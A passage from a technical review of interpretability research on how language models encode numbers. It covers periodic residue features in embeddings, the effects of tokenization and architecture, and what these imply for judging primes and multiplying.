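The network's architecture also matters. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two newer recurrent networks, learned representations from which a number's last digit can be read. Like the LSTM, they carry a running memory through the text, so recurrence doesn't explain why the LSTM failed to learn this. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

The LSTM did better with residual connections, which make each layer add to its input, as in a transformer, instead of replacing it. Its score rose from chance to 85 for odd versus even and to 39 for the last digit, and the unevenness of its within-class scatter fell from 8,569 to 1,048. A standard design choice, made for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, can therefore determine whether a network's embeddings separate numbers by their last digits.

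The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, had a smaller and less consistent effect. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, a standard choice, with Muon, introduced in 2024. The last-digit scores were:

| Network | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |

Each network's spectrum was nearly the same with either optimizer. In the transformer, power and readability rose together gradually during training, without the sudden jump that Nanda and colleagues saw in small networks learning modular addition.

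### Learning from sums alone

A model can also develop residue features without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights on addition alone. With numbers of up to nine digits, the embeddings developed sharp spectral peaks, and probes recovered the residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with both optimizers tested.

The reason seems to be that these numbers take up several tokens of three digits each. To add 123,456 and 654,789, the model has to work out 456 + 789 = 1,245, write 245 and carry 1. Each token of the answer is

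*c* = (*a* + *b* + carry) mod 1000

so ordinary addition now contains sums that wrap around. Since 1000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, a model that gets the residue modulo 1000 right also has to get these smaller residues right. The models use the same vectors for reading a token and for scoring it as a possible answer, which puts pressure directly on the embeddings.

When the numbers and their sums all stay below 1,000, every number is a single token and nothing wraps around. In this setting, the results varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance. Models trained with Muon developed peaks, but at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, only one of two runs learned to add new pairs of numbers, after memorising the training examples.

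These two experiments differ in more than the number of tokens, so Fu and colleagues also trained models on the same six-digit sums with two tokenizers. Only the tokenizer that split numbers into three-digit pieces led to readable residues. With the other, which gave most numbers their own token, the model learned neither the usual peaks nor the residues.

The periods also depend on the base in which numbers are written. When the model learned six-digit addition in base 15, probes could read residues modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but 16 is a power of 2, so addition modulo 16 doesn't split this way. This explains why the model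 might solve addition in parts in bases 10 and 15, but it doesn't fully explain base 16, because the last digit still determines whether a number is odd or even, and a model could in principle encode that.

### Reading tokens and writing tokens

Changing the tokenizer changes both how a model reads numbers and how it writes them. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) separates these effects. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on three-digit sums, using either whole-number or single-digit tokens for the question and for the answer, in all four combinations. They had the models write numbers from right to left to keep the carries simple.

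Models that wrote their answers in the same kind of token learned in similar ways, regardless of how the question was tokenized. When the answer was split into single digits, probes at the "=" sign could recover only the units digit, which the model was about to write. When the answer was a single token, probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a model computes what its next token requires and has little need to compute more.

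This fits Fu and colleagues' explanation, in which the pressure also comes from the answer tokens. It also shows that single-token answers don't always prevent a model from encoding digits. The two results are compatible because Baeumel and colleagues probed the answer inside their most accurate models, while Fu and colleagues probed the embeddings of the numbers. However, in the models that used whole-number tokens throughout, a linear probe recovered the units digit poorly, and a more flexible probe did much better.

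### Why pretrained embeddings helped GPT-2 to add

Fu and colleagues' experiments help explain why the GPT-2-XL model that Zhou and colleagues trained only on addition never developed Fourier features. Its sums all fit in single tokens, and such sums don't force a model to learn remainders. It still got 94.44% of test sums right, compared with 99.74% for the pretrained and fine-tuned version, so a model can evidently get most sums right by estimating the size of the answer.

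A smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters did much worse when trained from random weights, reaching only 53.95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then gave it the pretrained model's embeddings, kept them fixed, and trained all the other layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 100% in each of five runs, and the model learned much faster. The pretrained embeddings therefore contain something that makes addition easier to learn, and the other layers can learn to use it from training only on addition problems.

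Residue features are the most likely reason the frozen embeddings help, especially since Fu and colleagues later found that linear probes could read last digits almost perfectly from this GPT-2's embeddings. But the frozen embeddings also group numbers by size, which could help too, because a model that starts from random vectors has to learn from examples that 107 is close to 108. To test the two explanations separately, one could freeze embeddings with the fast waves removed, or embeddings like the LSTM's, which have the peaks without readable residues. If the residues explain the benefit, neither should help as much as the original embeddings.

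### Why words form circles

Frequencies explain the peaks but not the circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how circles can arise from the way words occur together. For two words *i* and *j*, they start from a score that is roughly

log(*P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words appear near each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate frequencies. The score is positive if the words appear together more often than they would by chance. Methods such as word2vec learn vectors that approximate the table of these scores by keeping its strongest patterns.

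Karkada and colleagues found that the score for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. March and May have about the same score as October and December. Let *C*(*d*) be the score of two months that are *d* months apart, and take a wave that goes through one cycle per year, with the value cos(2π*j*/12) for month *j*. Multiplying the table by this wave gives

Σ *C*(*i* − *j*) cos(2π*j*/12) = λ cos(2π*i*/12), where λ = Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*d*/12)

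with the first sum running over the twelve months *j* and the second over the twelve intervals *d*. The wave comes back with the same shape, multiplied by λ, so it is one of the table's basic patterns (an eigenvector). The matching sine wave is another, with the same λ. If nearby months have the highest scores and the scores fall off smoothly, these two slow waves are the strongest patterns that distinguish the months. An embedding that keeps them gives each month a cosine and a sine as coordinates, which places it on a circle.

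The predicted shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B. The circle of months survived when Karkada and colleagues removed all information about how often months appear together. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", depend on the season, and their links to the months were enough to put the months back in order. When the researchers used the words "one" to "seventeen" instead of seasonal words, they could not recover the circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of which words occur in a text, and circular arrangements emerged there too.

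Numbers, unlike months, don't return to their starting point. For sequences with two ends, such as historical years, Karkada and colleagues derive an open curve with smaller ripples. Slow waves are again the strongest, and faster ones are steadily weaker. This result could help explain how models represent size, but it predicts no special peak at period 10. Such a peak would require numbers ten apart, such as 20 and 30, to appear together more often than numbers nine or eleven apart.

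The theory also assumes that no position in the sequence is special, which is doubtful for numbers because people treat round ones differently. Still, these simple pair statistics contain some information about last digits. Fu and colleagues trained word2vec on the same text as their transformer, and probes on the word2vec embeddings scored 29.3 for the last digit.

### Which conclusions the theorem weakens

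The theorem mainly affects conclusions drawn from spectra alone. For example, peaks in the spectrum of GPT-2-XL's embeddings do not by themselves show that the embeddings separate numbers by last digit. Zhou and colleagues' results for GPT-J and Phi-2 have a similar weakness, although they use the spectrum of the scores that each layer gives to possible answers. Those scores are the layer's output multiplied by the unembedding, so if the unembedding's number vectors have a peak at period 10, almost any output will produce some wave of that period, whether or not the layer has computed a last digit. A convincing test has to show that the wave peaks at the right answer, or that removing it causes the expected mistakes.

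Zhou and colleagues' filtering experiment on their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL was a test of the second kind, and the theorem doesn't undermine its result. If the later layers could not read the fast waves, removing them should have done little harm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also began with a spectrum, but their case for the helix in GPT-J relies on patching. Their formula puts 27 and 37 at the same position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so it captures no difference between numbers with the same last digit except size. Patching in a vector rebuilt from the formula still had 86% of the effect of patching in the real one, so the omitted differences matter little to GPT-J when it adds. Feucht and colleagues changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers by swapping internal results between prompts, which also doesn't depend on interpreting a peak.

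These interventions support conclusions only about the models tested. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 4 12B, a newer Google model that processes text and images. In each model, they used distributed alignment search, the same method Feucht and colleagues used, to find the directions that carry the result of a sum. They ranked these directions by how closely each matched the model's Fourier features.

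In Llama, the 11 best-matching directions produced about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, the 11 best-matching directions produced only 23% and the other 11 about 7%, so the full effect required both sets together. Juan and colleagues also tried to set the answer directly by moving the vectors along the Fourier features. The intended number became the model's top choice in 52% of attempts in Llama but about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance. Trying other layers and positions in the prompt did not help.

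Gemma's vectors do contain periodic patterns, so this is another case where a visible pattern is weak evidence of what the model uses. The two models may differ partly because Llama writes a two-digit answer as one token, while Gemma writes it digit by digit. Juan and colleagues found that some directions in Gemma hold the number without much affecting the digit it is about to write. When they swapped the values along these directions between numbers with the same first digit, the digit after it changed to the intended one in 77.6% of cases. Gemma therefore works out more of the answer than its next token requires, but moving its vectors around Fourier circles mostly fails to control that answer.

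## Which remainders can models read, and what would they contribute to judging primes?

A model can add decimal numbers with little more than their sizes and last digits, so studies of addition concentrate on periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Judging quickly whether a number is prime calls for other remainders too. A number that ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 may still be a multiple of 3 or 7, and its last digit carries no information about this.

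### Remainders of single-token numbers

Fu and colleagues ran their linear probes on the number embeddings of eight pretrained models, for every modulus from 2 to 10. The scores are again Cohen's kappa in per cent, with 0 for guessing. The first five remainders in the table depend only on a number's last one to three digits, and the other four on all of its digits:

| Model | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
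|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | 9.6 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | 4.0 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 35.2 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | 60.6 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
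| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | 53.4 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

Probes can read the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in every model. For modulo 3, the scores range from chance in both GPT-2 models to 99.8 in Llama-3-8B, where the probe gets about one number in a thousand wrong. The remainder modulo 7 is readable only in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The probe's score there was 84.4, which means it was right for about 87% of numbers.

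Fu and colleagues observe that the harder moduli become readable in larger or newer models. Size alone can't explain this, because Mamba-2.8B scores 99.4 for modulus 3, while the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B scores only 48.5.

Some scores are well below zero. GPT-2 XL's −12.8 for modulus 7 means the probe was right about 3% of the time, when guessing would give 14%. This is probably because numbers with similar embeddings often have different remainders. The vector for 52, for example, is likely to resemble those for 53, 62 and 152, which are close to it or share most of its digits, but none of these has the same remainder modulo 7. A probe that classifies a new number by its similarity to others will therefore tend to predict a wrong remainder.

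### Why 3 and 7 are harder than 2 and 5

Because 10 is a multiple of both 2 and 5, a number's last digit is enough to tell whether it is divisible by either. Divisibility by 3 or 7 depends on every digit, because neither divides any power of 10. The usual test for 3 is to add the digits and check whether the sum is a multiple of 3.

Storing each digit separately is not enough to store the remainder modulo 3. Suppose a linear probe reads such a representation by giving each digit a score that depends on the digit and its position, then adding the scores. The pair 12 and 21 has the same digits in the same positions as the pair 11 and 22, so the two pairs have the same total score. But 12 and 21 are multiples of 3, while 11 and 22 are not. To separate them, the probe would need both numbers of one pair to score above a threshold and both of the other below it, which is impossible when the totals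 are equal. A similar argument rules out near-perfect sorting into three classes. The embeddings of Llama-3-8B must therefore contain something beyond separate digits, such as a wave of period 3.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Integers Based on Residue Classes via Modern Deep Learning Algorithms*, trained several networks to find remainders of numbers up to about 4.3 billion and found that the results depended heavily on the form of the input. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, was right about a third of the time for modulus 3 when it received only the digits, which is no better than chance. When they added the sum of the digits to its input, it was always right. Simpler networks still failed with the sum. Wu and colleagues suggest that BERT succeeded because it has a separate embedding for each possible sum. There are fewer than a hundred possible sums,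 so BERT could learn which remainder goes with each.

The problem is even easier when the input contains waves of the right period. Wu and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear regression to 150 numbers, using one sine and one cosine of period 3, and found

remainder of *n* modulo 3 = 1 − 0.577 sin(2π*n*/3) − cos(2π*n*/3)

This is exact for every whole number. For example, when *n* = 7, the sine is 0.866 and the cosine is −0.5, which gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Three pairs of waves did the same for modulus 7. A model that has such waves can read the remainder directly from them, so the difficult step is producing the waves from decimal digits. Training can store the result in the embedding of each single-token number, but there are too many longer numbers to do the same for them.

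### Numbers that take up two tokens

Take a six-digit number that a tokenizer splits into two three-digit tokens, *a* and *b*. Its value is

*n* = 1000*a* + *b*

If *n* = 1000*a* + *b*, then *n* has the same remainder modulo 3 as *a* + *b*, because 1000 = 3 × 333 + 1. It has the same remainder modulo 7 as *b* − *a*, because 1001 = 7 × 143, which makes 1000 equivalent to −1 modulo 7.

The number 123,456 splits into the tokens 123 and 456. Their sum is 579 = 3 × 193, so 123,456 is divisible by 3. Their difference is 456 − 123 = 333 = 7 × 47 + 4, so the remainder modulo 7 is 4, which matches 123,456 = 7 × 17,636 + 4. The same difference also gives the remainders modulo 11 and 13, because 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13.

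A model could use these rules without dividing. It would need each token's remainder, and could then add or subtract two angles on a circle, much as it does when adding numbers. Llama-3-8B has the remainders for division by 3 but apparently not by 7, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read from its embeddings.

The rule for 3 also works however the tokenizer splits the number. If it splits 12,345 into *a* = 123 and *b* = 45, the number is 100*a* + *b*, which is still equivalent to *a* + *b* modulo 3 because every power of 10 leaves remainder 1. But 100 leaves remainder 2 modulo 7, so the model would first have to detect how many digits the last token has, then use 2*a* + *b* instead of *b* − *a*.

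Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999, which take up two or three tokens. They probed the vector at a number's last token in a middle layer, so attention had a chance to bring in the earlier digits:

| Model | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
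| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |

Accuracy for modulus 7 is at chance in all seven models. It is the only modulus in the table that always requires the whole number. When the last token holds the last three digits, that token alone determines the remainder for every other modulus, so the high scores for 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1000 are weak evidence that a model has combined several tokens into one value.

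The test did not include DeepSeek-V3, the one model with readable remainders modulo 7, so it is unknown whether it can still produce them for longer numbers. Fu and colleagues also did not report results for modulus 3 in this test. This gap matters more for judging primes, because several of these models have what is needed to compute remainders modulo 3, and divisibility by 3 rules out far more numbers than divisibility by 7.

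### What each feature is worth

Kosoy's estimate for a licence plate started from a chance of 1/ln *n* and raised it for each small prime that did not divide the number. Ruling out a prime *p* leaves a fraction (*p* − 1)/*p* of all numbers but every prime larger than *p*, so the chance rises by a factor of *p*/(*p* − 1):

chance of being prime ≈ (1/ln *n*) × 2/1 × 5/4 × 3/2 × 7/6 …

with one factor for each prime that has been ruled out. The following table is an original calculation for numbers near one million, not a measurement of any model. The last column assumes a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, on which the guesser answers "prime" unless it has found a factor.

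| What the guesser knows | Chance of being prime | Composites not ruled out | Accuracy on the balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 7.2% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Not divisible by 2 or 5 | 18.1% | 35.3% | 82.3% |
| Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 27.1% | 20.9% | 89.5% |
| Not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 31.7% | 16.8% | 91.6% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the last digit. Adding the remainder modulo 3 raises accuracy on the balanced test by about seven percentage points, and adding the remainder modulo 7 raises it by only two more. Even GPT-2's embeddings hold enough information for the 82.3% accuracy, although there is no evidence that GPT-2 could use it this way.

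A rough idea of a number's size is enough to estimate its chance of being prime. The chance is about 7.2% near one million and 6.9% near two million. Zhu and colleagues probed for log₂ *n*, which can be multiplied by 0.693 to get ln *n*. Their readings were often off by more than 1%, but even a 10% error in *n* would change the estimated chance by less than a hundredth of its value.

These features would not improve a yes-or-no answer for numbers drawn at random. Near one million, even a number that has passed all four tests is more likely composite than prime, so the best answer is always "composite", which is right 92.8% of the time. "Prime" becomes the better guess only after every prime up to 43 has been ruled out as a divisor. The features would still help a guesser estimate the probability that a number is prime, which matters for bets like the one on the licence plate 7614829.

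If a guesser has ruled out divisibility by 2 and 5, "prime" is the better answer for numbers up to about 150. Ruling out 3 as well raises the limit to about 1,800, and also ruling out 7 raises it to about 6,300.

### The mistakes such a heuristic would make

A model that uses only a few remainders cannot distinguish a prime from a composite with no small factors. If it classifies 89 as prime because 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, it should also classify 91 as prime, although 91 = 7 × 13. The composites it mistakes for primes should therefore be mainly those whose smallest prime factor it cannot detect.

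The embedding probes suggest different mistakes for different models, if those models judge primes with the remainders that probes can read:

| Remainders used | Example of a model | First composites it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | GPT-2 | 9, 21, 27, 33, 39 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | Llama-3-8B | 49, 77, 91, 119, 121 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | DeepSeek-V3 | 121, 143, 169, 187, 209 |

The prediction can hold even if the model doesn't call these numbers prime. A model with a high threshold for answering "prime" might call every number near one million composite, including the primes. It should still assign roughly the same probability of being prime to a prime and to a composite of similar size without small factors, and a much lower probability to a multiple of 3. A good test would therefore look at the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as well as its final answers.

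Small numbers are poor test cases for two reasons. First, 13 of the 16 composites below 100 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are multiples of 3. For the same reason, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models choose, could not separate a preference for primes from avoidance of multiples of 3. Second, lists of small primes are common in text, so a model may have memorised that 89 is prime and 91 is not. It could even store whether a number is prime in the number's embedding, just as it stores the remainder modulo 3. A model's wrong answers may also come from mistakes in the text it learned from.

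Memory is a much less likely explanation when the numbers are random and have six or more digits, because few such numbers appear in training text next to the word "prime". A model would also have to calculate remainders for these numbers from several tokens.

### What models answer

In the best-known test of quick answers about primes, Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 whether each of 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime (*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, 2023). Across this and two other tasks, both models gave "yes" or "no" as their first token over 95% of the time, so the verdict almost always came from a single forward pass. Both called more than half of the primes composite, then supported the verdict with invented factors. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is 13 × 745 and that 10733 is 3 × 3577.

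Both products have nearly the right size (9,685 and 10,731) but the wrong last digit. No multiple of 745 ends in 7, so GPT-4 evidently did not choose these factors by their last digits. When asked separately whether 3 divides 10733, it answered no. Over all three tasks, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims in this way and ChatGPT 67%. This suggests that GPT-4 produced the false factors to justify a verdict it had already given, and that they are weak evidence of how it reached that verdict.

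A sensible heuristic could explain why the models rejected most of these primes, although this looks like the opposite of the predicted mistake. Only about 11% of numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. Among those not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, the share is about 48%, so someone who had checked all four divisors would still have a slight reason to answer "composite". If the models guessed this way, they should have accepted most primes below about 6,300 and rejected most of the larger ones. However, a model that always answers "no" would also reject most primes, and a test that contains only primes cannot distinguish this habit from the heuristic or show whether the models mistake composites for primes.

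Zhang and colleagues expected poor results because a single pass allows too few sequential steps. They cite theoretical work implying that a transformer cannot test primality in one pass unless the problem can be solved with very little memory. That limit applies to numbers of unlimited length. Below one million, the remainders for the 168 primes up to 997 are enough to determine whether a number is prime, and a network could in principle calculate them in parallel. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the error rate fell to at most 10%.

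More recent tests have similar gaps. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) reused the primality questions from the 2023 study in *HALoGEN*, a benchmark of false statements by 14 models, and told the models to begin with "yes" or "no". This format is well suited to studying single-pass answers, but the correct answer is still always "yes".

Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, included composites. They gave five commercial models, among them OpenAI's o1, a list of 25 numbers to check, and let them write out their steps. The models made most of their mistakes on large primes, but size did not matter for Mersenne primes, which are primes of the form 2^*p* − 1 and often appear in texts about mathematics. They also often accepted composites of the same form. All but one of the five composites on the list lack small factors:

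| Composite | Smallest factor |
|---|---|
| 2^11 − 1 | 23 |
| 2^23 − 1 | 47 |
| 2^27 − 1 | 7 |
| 2^29 − 1 | 233 |
| 2^37 − 1 | 223 |

A heuristic based on small remainders would produce false "prime" verdicts on such numbers. But a model that had only learned to associate the form 2^*p* − 1 with primes would make the same mistakes, and this better explains why size mattered for other primes but not for Mersenne primes. Rahman and Mishra also wrote these numbers as powers, so the models could not read the last digit from the question.

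Two errors do not fit this kind of heuristic well. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) reproduces an answer in which GPT-4 worked through possible factors of 4323 in writing and concluded that it was prime. The number equals 3 × 11 × 131, so a model that could use the remainder modulo 3 should have rejected it. GPT-4 wrote that dividing by 3 gives "1441 with a remainder", although 1441 is the exact result.

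The other is a false factorisation, 10463 = 103 × 101. The product of 103 and 101 is 10,403, and 10,463 is prime. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, traced this claim to three fragments of the input, "104", "63" and "prime". Their method places fragments of a prompt in many random contexts and measures how often the same false output returns. The result suggests that the model learned associations between particular pieces of text, but the method only identifies which inputs trigger the error, not what happens inside the model.

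### Networks trained on related problems

Small transformers can learn to use remainders when researchers supply them. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained such networks to predict whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it, and to predict its Möbius function. The Möbius function is 0 if the number is not squarefree. Otherwise, it is 1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

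*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) discusses experiments in which networks were given a number's remainders on division by many primes. The networks predicted whether the number was squarefree better than chance, but struggled to beat guessing on the Möbius function itself. The difference makes sense because parity helps predict whether a number is squarefree. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41% of even ones, since half of all even numbers are multiples of 4 and so not squarefree. The rule "squarefree if odd" is right about 70% of the time, against 61% for always answering "squarefree". No such shortcut is known for the sign of the Möbius function, which depends on all the number's prime factors at once.

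As with the squarefree property, small remainders rule out many numbers as primes without settling the rest. The 2025 paper *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* trained a transformer from scratch on the sequence of whole numbers up to 10^11, with each number written as a tree that describes its factorisation. When predicting the next number's tree, the transformer tended to confuse primes with other squarefree numbers. Multiples of 4 and 9 recur at fixed intervals, so a network could learn where they fall much more easily than which of the remaining numbers are prime. But the transformer never saw decimal numbers in ordinary text, so its mistakes are only a hint about how a language model judges primes.

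### Looking inside the model

A brief search of the literature found no probe for primality in a language model and no intervention that tests whether a model's judgments about primes depend on remainders. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest result. They built 18 kinds of task, including one on primes and factorisation, and tested six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. A linear probe on a model's internal vectors just before it answered could predict fairly well whether the model would fail without a tool.

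The probe therefore detects how difficult a question is for the model. On questions about primes, it could succeed using only the size of the number. The study also pools its accuracy figures across all the tasks. Its example of a hard question is whether 104,729 is prime, but a model might well have memorised that number as the 10,000th prime.

Llama-3-8B would be a good model for a causal test because its embeddings clearly contain the remainder modulo 3. Researchers could ask it whether 97 is prime and change only the part of the vector that carries this remainder, which is 1 for 97. Changing it to 0 would make the number look like a multiple of 3, so the probability of "no" should rise if the model uses this feature. Changing it to 2 should have little effect, because 3 would still not divide the number. If both changes shifted the answer equally, that would mean only that the intervention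 had disturbed the vector. If neither change shifted it, that would suggest that Llama-3-8B judges 97 from memory or by some other feature.

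## Do these features drive quick guesses about digits and program outputs?

A model asked whether a number is prime only has to choose between yes and no, while other quick questions require a digit or a whole number. The features that help with addition are much more useful for some of these questions than for others. They could supply the first and last digits of a product, but they provide no information about a distant digit of π.

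### The ends and the middle of a product

Take 347 × 682 = 236,654. The product ends in 4 because 7 × 2 = 14, and a rough estimate of 350 × 700 = 245,000 gives the leading 2. Pathways like the two that Haiku uses for addition could therefore supply both ends of the answer. The digits in between depend on carries, as the schoolbook method shows:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
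|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×2 = 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7×8 + 4×2 = 64 | 1 | 65 | 5 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 7×6 + 4×8 + 3×2 = 80 | 6 | 86 | 6 | 8 |
| Thousands | 4×6 + 3×8 = 48 | 8 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Ten thousands | 3×6 = 18 | 5 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When a model adds two numbers, the carry is only ever 0 or 1. Here it goes up to 8.

More precise features would help a little. A model that could multiply modulo 100 would get the last two digits of 47 × 82 = 3,854. To get the second digit from the left, it would need an estimate of the product that was at most 2.8% too low or 1.4% too high. That is already difficult, given how imprecise Zhu and colleagues' size readings were.

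Models' accuracy follows this pattern in some tests. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports high accuracy on the digits at both ends of a product and low accuracy on those in the middle. In its example, 48 × 39 = 1872, the final 2 depends only on 8 and 9, but the 7 depends on 8×3, 4×9 and the carry from 8×9.

Other models had trouble with the last digit too. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral 7B in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, repeating each question many times with random parts of the network switched off to see how stable the answer was. On ten products of two five-digit numbers, Mistral gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.99, but the correct last digit only 0.22. The last digit's probability rose to 0.55 when they supplied all the earlier digits of the answer, although the last digit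 doesn't depend on them.

They think the models find the first digit by rounding, for example treating 592 × 392 as 600 × 400. The trouble with the last digit may come partly from failing to detect where the answer ends. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, the two Llama 2 models most often stopped after five digits, and wrote the final 4 in only about 20% of samples. A model that writes from left to right has to detect that it has reached the units digit before it can use a feature for the last digit.

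These two studies show only that the errors partly match what size and last-digit features would produce. Naganna and colleagues found causal evidence that neurons for ranges, remainders and digit patterns also matter for products below 1,000, which Llama 3 models write as one token. Replacing the activity of the neurons shared by all three question formats with its average severely weakened the correct answer, while doing the same to as many random neurons had little effect. But they intervened on all the types of neuron together, so the experiment doesn't show that the remainder neurons supply the last digit.

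### Why transformers fail to learn long multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the complete answers, and a 12-layer version did no better. The two-layer model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between.

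The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy when the researchers trained it with implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first included the written working, and the researchers removed eight more tokens of it after each pass through the data until only the question and answer were left. The network therefore had to compute the missing steps internally. Its first-layer attention heads each attend to one digit from each number and store information about the two digits' product at various positions in the text. The second layer then collects the products used to compute the next digit.

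So the network is large enough to multiply, but it does not learn the method through ordinary training. Bai and colleagues also trained it without written working but made it predict the total for each column, such as 14, 65 and 86 in the table above. It reached 99% accuracy. They conclude that ordinary training gets stuck because the middle digits depend on many distant digits at once.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) disputes this diagnosis. In the schoolbook method, each step needs only two digits and a carry, so the long-range dependency comes from how the problem is laid out, not from multiplication itself.

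*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, October 2026) suggests that layout matters a great deal. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of four-digit numbers. With the digits written together, it got 1% of the answers right. With a space between digits, it got 89%, and two further runs got 80% and 78%. The researchers' preferred explanation is that spaces provide extra positions for computing the next digit. A transformer predicts each token from the position before it, so without spaces the vector at one digit has to represent that digit and help compute the next. They have not ruled out that the network simply benefits from having more positions to compute in, whatever it uses them for.

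The vectors at these spaces form a ring, with the carries in order around it. To test whether the network uses these vectors, Satariyan and colleagues copied them between problems in which a column had the same sum of products but a different carry. If a column's products add up to 80, for example, a carry of 6 gives the digit 6 and a carry of 9 gives the digit 9. For the thousands column, copying the vector after the third layer produced the digit that matched the new carry in 46% of cases, and copying it after the fifth layer did so in 84%. The experiment doesn't show whether the copied vector contains the carry (9 in the example) or the total (89).

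### Does Fourier structure do the multiplying?

Both successful networks have Fourier structure. In the network Bai and colleagues trained, the ten digits sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A period-2 wave separates the two pentagons, and a period-5 wave spaces the digits around each of them. In the network Satariyan and colleagues trained, the digit embeddings form a single circle in order from 0 to 9.

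Bai and colleagues fitted waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, plus a constant, to the network's values for the ten digits. The median R² was 0.84 for the embeddings and 0.99 for the final layer. Because the formula has six adjustable values for every ten data points, it would reach about 0.56 even on random numbers, clearly less than in either case. The network that failed to learn multiplication showed no such pattern in its final layer.

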